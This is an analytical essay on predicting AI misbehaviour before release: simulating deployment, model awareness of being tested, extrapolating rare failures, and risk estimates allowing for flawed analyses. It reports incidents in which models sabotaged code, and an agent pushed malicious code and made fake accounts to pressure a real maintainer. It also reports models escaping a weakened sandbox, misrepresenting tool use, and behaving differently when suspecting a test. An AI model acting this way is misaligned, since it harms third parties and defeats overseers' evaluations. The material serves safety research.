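Some tests show only that a failure can happen. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe experimental scenarios in which leading models sabotaged code or assisted fraud. The researchers designed these scenarios to elicit failures, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often models commit sabotage in ordinary use.

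If provocative tests always inflated the rate by the same factor, a company could estimate that factor from earlier models and divide by it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried a similar correction at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The company's standard tests include real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. They fitted a line, on log scales, relating past models' results on these prompts to their rates of misbehaviour after release, then used it to predict the rates for a new model, GPT-5.4. Predictions from ordinary conversations were closer than the line's predictions for six of the nine kinds of forbidden content.

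The difficult prompts also poorly predicted whether a problem would grow or shrink. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, they predicted the right direction 54% of the time, little better than chance. Ordinary conversations predicted it correctly 92% of the time, though there were fewer than 30 such comparisons. The difficult prompts' poor results may be partly a selection effect. If testers pick prompts on which an old model failed, its successor can look safer even if it fails just as often as the old model on other prompts.

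### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues test a new model on ordinary conversations before its release. They take recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same checker reads real conversations with the new model, so the company can compare the forecast with the outcome. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

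OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Over 60 forecasts, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour in three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and a forecaster who copied the previous model's rates would get much of the ranking right.

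The researchers made that comparison for GPT-5.4. They fixed their forecasts before they looked at the outcomes, although they had updated their software after the model's release. The simulation's forecasts were more accurate than the previous model's rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better overall on the score the researchers had chosen in advance. They were more accurate for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. When rates change little between models, the simulation's errors are larger than the change.

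Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rate, so any gap had to come from differences between the simulated software and the real thing. Those differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

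This check lets a company measure the simulation's bias on a released model before using it on the next one. But the errors from the software and from changes in what users ask sometimes partly cancelled each other out, so fixing only one could make a particular forecast worse.

Outsiders can run a weaker version of this test with public data. Using WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, Williams and colleagues made predictions that were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. AI agents are harder to simulate than chat because they act on files and websites that keep changing, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judging model mistook the imitation for the real run only 11.6% of the time. This rose to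 49.5% when the imitating model had access to the original code and records of past tool use, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing.

### When a model suspects a test

Williams and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. For every kind of traditional test, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones.

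Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In tests of whether the model acts as intended, its written reasoning mentioned such a test in between 1.2% and 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in real use. The figures show that suspicion is much more common in tests, but not how much it changes behaviour. Suspicion might not improve behaviour, because a model that thinks a situation is fake may also think that nothing it does there can hurt anyone.

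In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests with the usual safeguards off, AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, mostly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person maintaining it. Nobody was harmed. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation. If that belief caused the attack, the model would attack people it knows to be real less often than the tests suggest.

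AISI (2026) replayed the incident. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the attack rate did not fall when they edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) add in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

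The model's faulty arguments also all favoured the conclusion that the targets were simulated. If it had been honestly confused, it should sometimes have erred towards thinking they were real. Anthropic likewise found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. These findings make it unlikely that a sincere belief in a simulation explains most of the attacks. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the replays were themselves simulations and the model may not have believed the edited summary. Still, Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A forecaster has no good reason to discount the Mythos 5 result on that ground.

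A better reason to discount some of the replay figures is that the runs start partway through a task. In Anthropic's replay, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Those runs began at a chosen point in the transcript, after the model's authorised attempts had failed. To get a rate per task, a forecaster has to multiply the 83% by the chance of reaching that point. If only one of Mythos 5's 43 original runs got there, the rate per task would be about 2%.

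Newer models have behaved better in tests. In a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). But Anthropic warned that the new model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI and Anthropic already disagree about whether newer models behaved better in the incident replays because of better training or because they were aware of being tested, according to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026).

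If Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in a share s of the scenarios and never misbehaved in those, its misbehaviour rate in the remaining scenarios would be 3.1% / (1 − s), rather than the 3.1% measured across all scenarios.

| Share of scenarios in which the model suspected a test | Rate in the others |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 6.2% |
| 80% | 15.5% |
| 92% | 39% |

The model's suspicion that it was being tested could account for the whole improvement over Mythos 5 only if it was present in about 92% of scenarios and always prevented misbehaviour. Counting only voiced suspicion may underestimate how often the model was suspicious, because a model needn't write down everything that affects its answer. If suspicion instead made the model more reckless, its misbehaviour rate without suspicion would be below 3.1%.

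The weakened sandbox complicates the forecast further, since most users won't give the model such easy opportunities to misbehave. The rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower than 3.1%, so a forecaster should keep that estimate but widen the range around it. The comparison with Mythos 5 is more reliable than either figure alone, because the weakened sandbox affected both models.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

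A model that fails a task five times out of five might still succeed occasionally. Similarly, a model that misbehaves in none of 1,000 test conversations could still have a true misbehaviour rate as high as 0.3%. At that rate, it would misbehave in about 3,000 of every million conversations.

This error is lopsided, but it isn't a statistical bias, because the estimates are right on average over many tests. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 100,000. About 99% of tests with 1,000 conversations will find no failures, giving an estimate of zero. Nearly all the rest will find one failure, giving an estimate 100 times too high. A company that runs one test will therefore almost certainly get a figure that is too low. Larger tests help only up to a point. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

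Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a small test by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure. A query that produces a refusal almost every time may still have a one-in-a-million chance, p, of producing a harmful answer. The researchers can estimate p by running the query many times or, for a specific answer, calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each word. They then convert it to a score,

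ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. The statistics of extreme values suggest that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line. If ψ(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds,

log(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b, so ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a,

where a is negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to a larger n. Converting the score back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) gives the chance of failure for the riskiest query that n users are likely to send.

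On this line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies log p by the same fraction. In the invented example below, that fraction is two-thirds, so the first tenfold increase raises p from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴.

| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest query causes a failure |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

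If the tester had run each of the 1,000 test queries once, there would probably have been no failures. But the forecast is that at least one of 100,000 users will find a query that produces a failure about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for harmful information about 19 chemical and biological topics, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Over all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these errors made little absolute difference.

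The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. So the correction for missing rare failures usually overshoots. In a related experiment, the overestimates grew as the forecasts reached further. This matters because the study tested increases of at most a thousandfold, and real use may be a million times larger than a test.

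The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers. Determined attackers change their approach when one fails, and people find new uses for a more capable model. Either could make the forecast too low, so someone extending the line to billions of queries can't assume that the forecast will still err on the high side.

### When the analysis may be wrong

Suppose a company combines its tests, simulations and safeguards into one analysis, which concludes that a release has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance only if the analysis is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound analysis,

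P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A).

If there is a 1% chance that the analysis is unsound, and a catastrophe would then have a probability of one in a thousand, the total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011,

or 11 in a million. Ten of those 11 come from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. The result depends almost entirely on the probability of catastrophe in that case, which is also the number the company knows least about.

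| Chance of catastrophe if the analysis is unsound | Overall chance, per million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 101 |
| 1 in 10 | 1,001 |

A mistake could just as well have made the original estimate too high, but the table shows that allowing for this barely lowers the estimate. Even if a flawed analysis meant there was no risk at all, the estimate would fall by only 1%, whereas it could rise by a factor of 10,000 because it started close to zero. Ord and colleagues note that the same reasoning lowers estimates close to 100% and has little effect on those in between. For example, a 1% chance that the analysis is flawed can move an estimate of 10% only to between 9.9% and 10.9%.

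A 1% chance of a serious flaw isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Serious flaws also occur in the physical sciences. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

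Their main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One safety analysis put the risk from a type of exotic matter below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of error, there is a 0.3% chance that the argument contains a mistake, which is more than a million times the risk it was meant to establish. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist later spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. At that level, the exact figure matters far less than how far people trust the physics.

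Two researchers found a flaw in the safety case for one of these colliders after it had been running for five years. The argument relied on the Earth having survived so far, but nobody would be around to observe it if it hadn't. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the earlier limit. Doubt should raise a very small estimate on average, but finding a particular mistake can still lower it.

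A company can reduce the doubt with a second analysis that reaches the same conclusion independently. If each analysis has a 1% chance of being unsound, both are unsound one time in 10,000, and the estimate in the example drops from 11 in a million to 1.1 in a million. In practice, two analyses of an AI model may rely on the same test results or both assume that the model's written reasoning is honest, which can make them unsound together much more often.

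### A range or a single number

A company that wants to avoid choosing a probability for the case in which its analysis is unsound could use a method suggested in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026). Lohn imagines a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden sides. Only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have a star, so the Plausibility of rolling one is 4/6. Someone who assumed that the hidden sides were like the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3.

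He divides an expert's view into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. He calculates the probability as C / (C + N), so a policymaker who asked only for a probability could get 25% from two experts with very different views. One, with C = 0.25 and N = 0.75, claims to know everything relevant. The other, with C = 0.001 and N = 0.003, has almost no evidence either way and considers a catastrophe 99.7% plausible.

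Applied to the company's analysis, with the 1% doubt treated as ignorance, the method gives a very wide range.

| Way of treating the 1% doubt | Result, per million |
|---|---|
| Belief | 0.99 |
| Lohn's probability, C / (C + N) | 1 |
| One-in-a-thousand risk if the analysis is unsound | 11 |
| Ignorance split evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe | about 5,000 |
| Plausibility | about 10,000 |

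The second row shows a problem with converting the range back into one number. Lohn's formula leaves out ignorance, which amounts to assuming that the risk is the same whether or not the analysis is sound. It therefore gives the original one in a million, with no correction for model error. Splitting the ignorance evenly gives an answer 5,000 times as high with no more evidence behind it. Keeping the range avoids both mistakes.

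Combining experts' estimates requires further choices. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If both assign the rest to no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities and also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

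*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and objects to any government use of these probabilities. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The essay argues that neither past cases nor an accepted theory supports such figures, and that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong. It adds that a good forecasting record is little help, because the record might not reveal that someone consistently exaggerates tiny risks. The essay compares a perfect forecaster with one who is identical except that they never give a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster would score better.

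This is a strong objection to treating 3% or 0.38% as a measurement, but it gives a government or company no alternative. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that rough expert probabilities are unavoidable when someone has to choose, because doing nothing is also a choice. A company that releases its model has acted as if the risk were acceptable, whether or not anyone wrote down a number.

If the company wants a single number, it has to average over what it doesn't know. Suppose it thinks the chance of catastrophe under an unsound analysis is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. The overall risk is then 29 in a million, of which 25 in a million comes from the 1 in 100 possibility. Reporting only the total would hide how much it depends on whether 1 in 100 is believable.

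The question can be easier to answer if the company starts from the largest risk it would accept. Suppose it would cancel a release if the risk of catastrophe exceeded 1 in 10,000. If there is a 1% chance that its analysis is unsound, the risk reaches that limit when the chance of catastrophe in the unsound case is about 1%. Its staff then only have to judge whether that chance is above or below 1%. Ord and colleagues did the same for the Large Hadron Collider. They calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They had no estimate of that chance, but they thought anyone who wanted to go ahead should have to argue that it was low enough.
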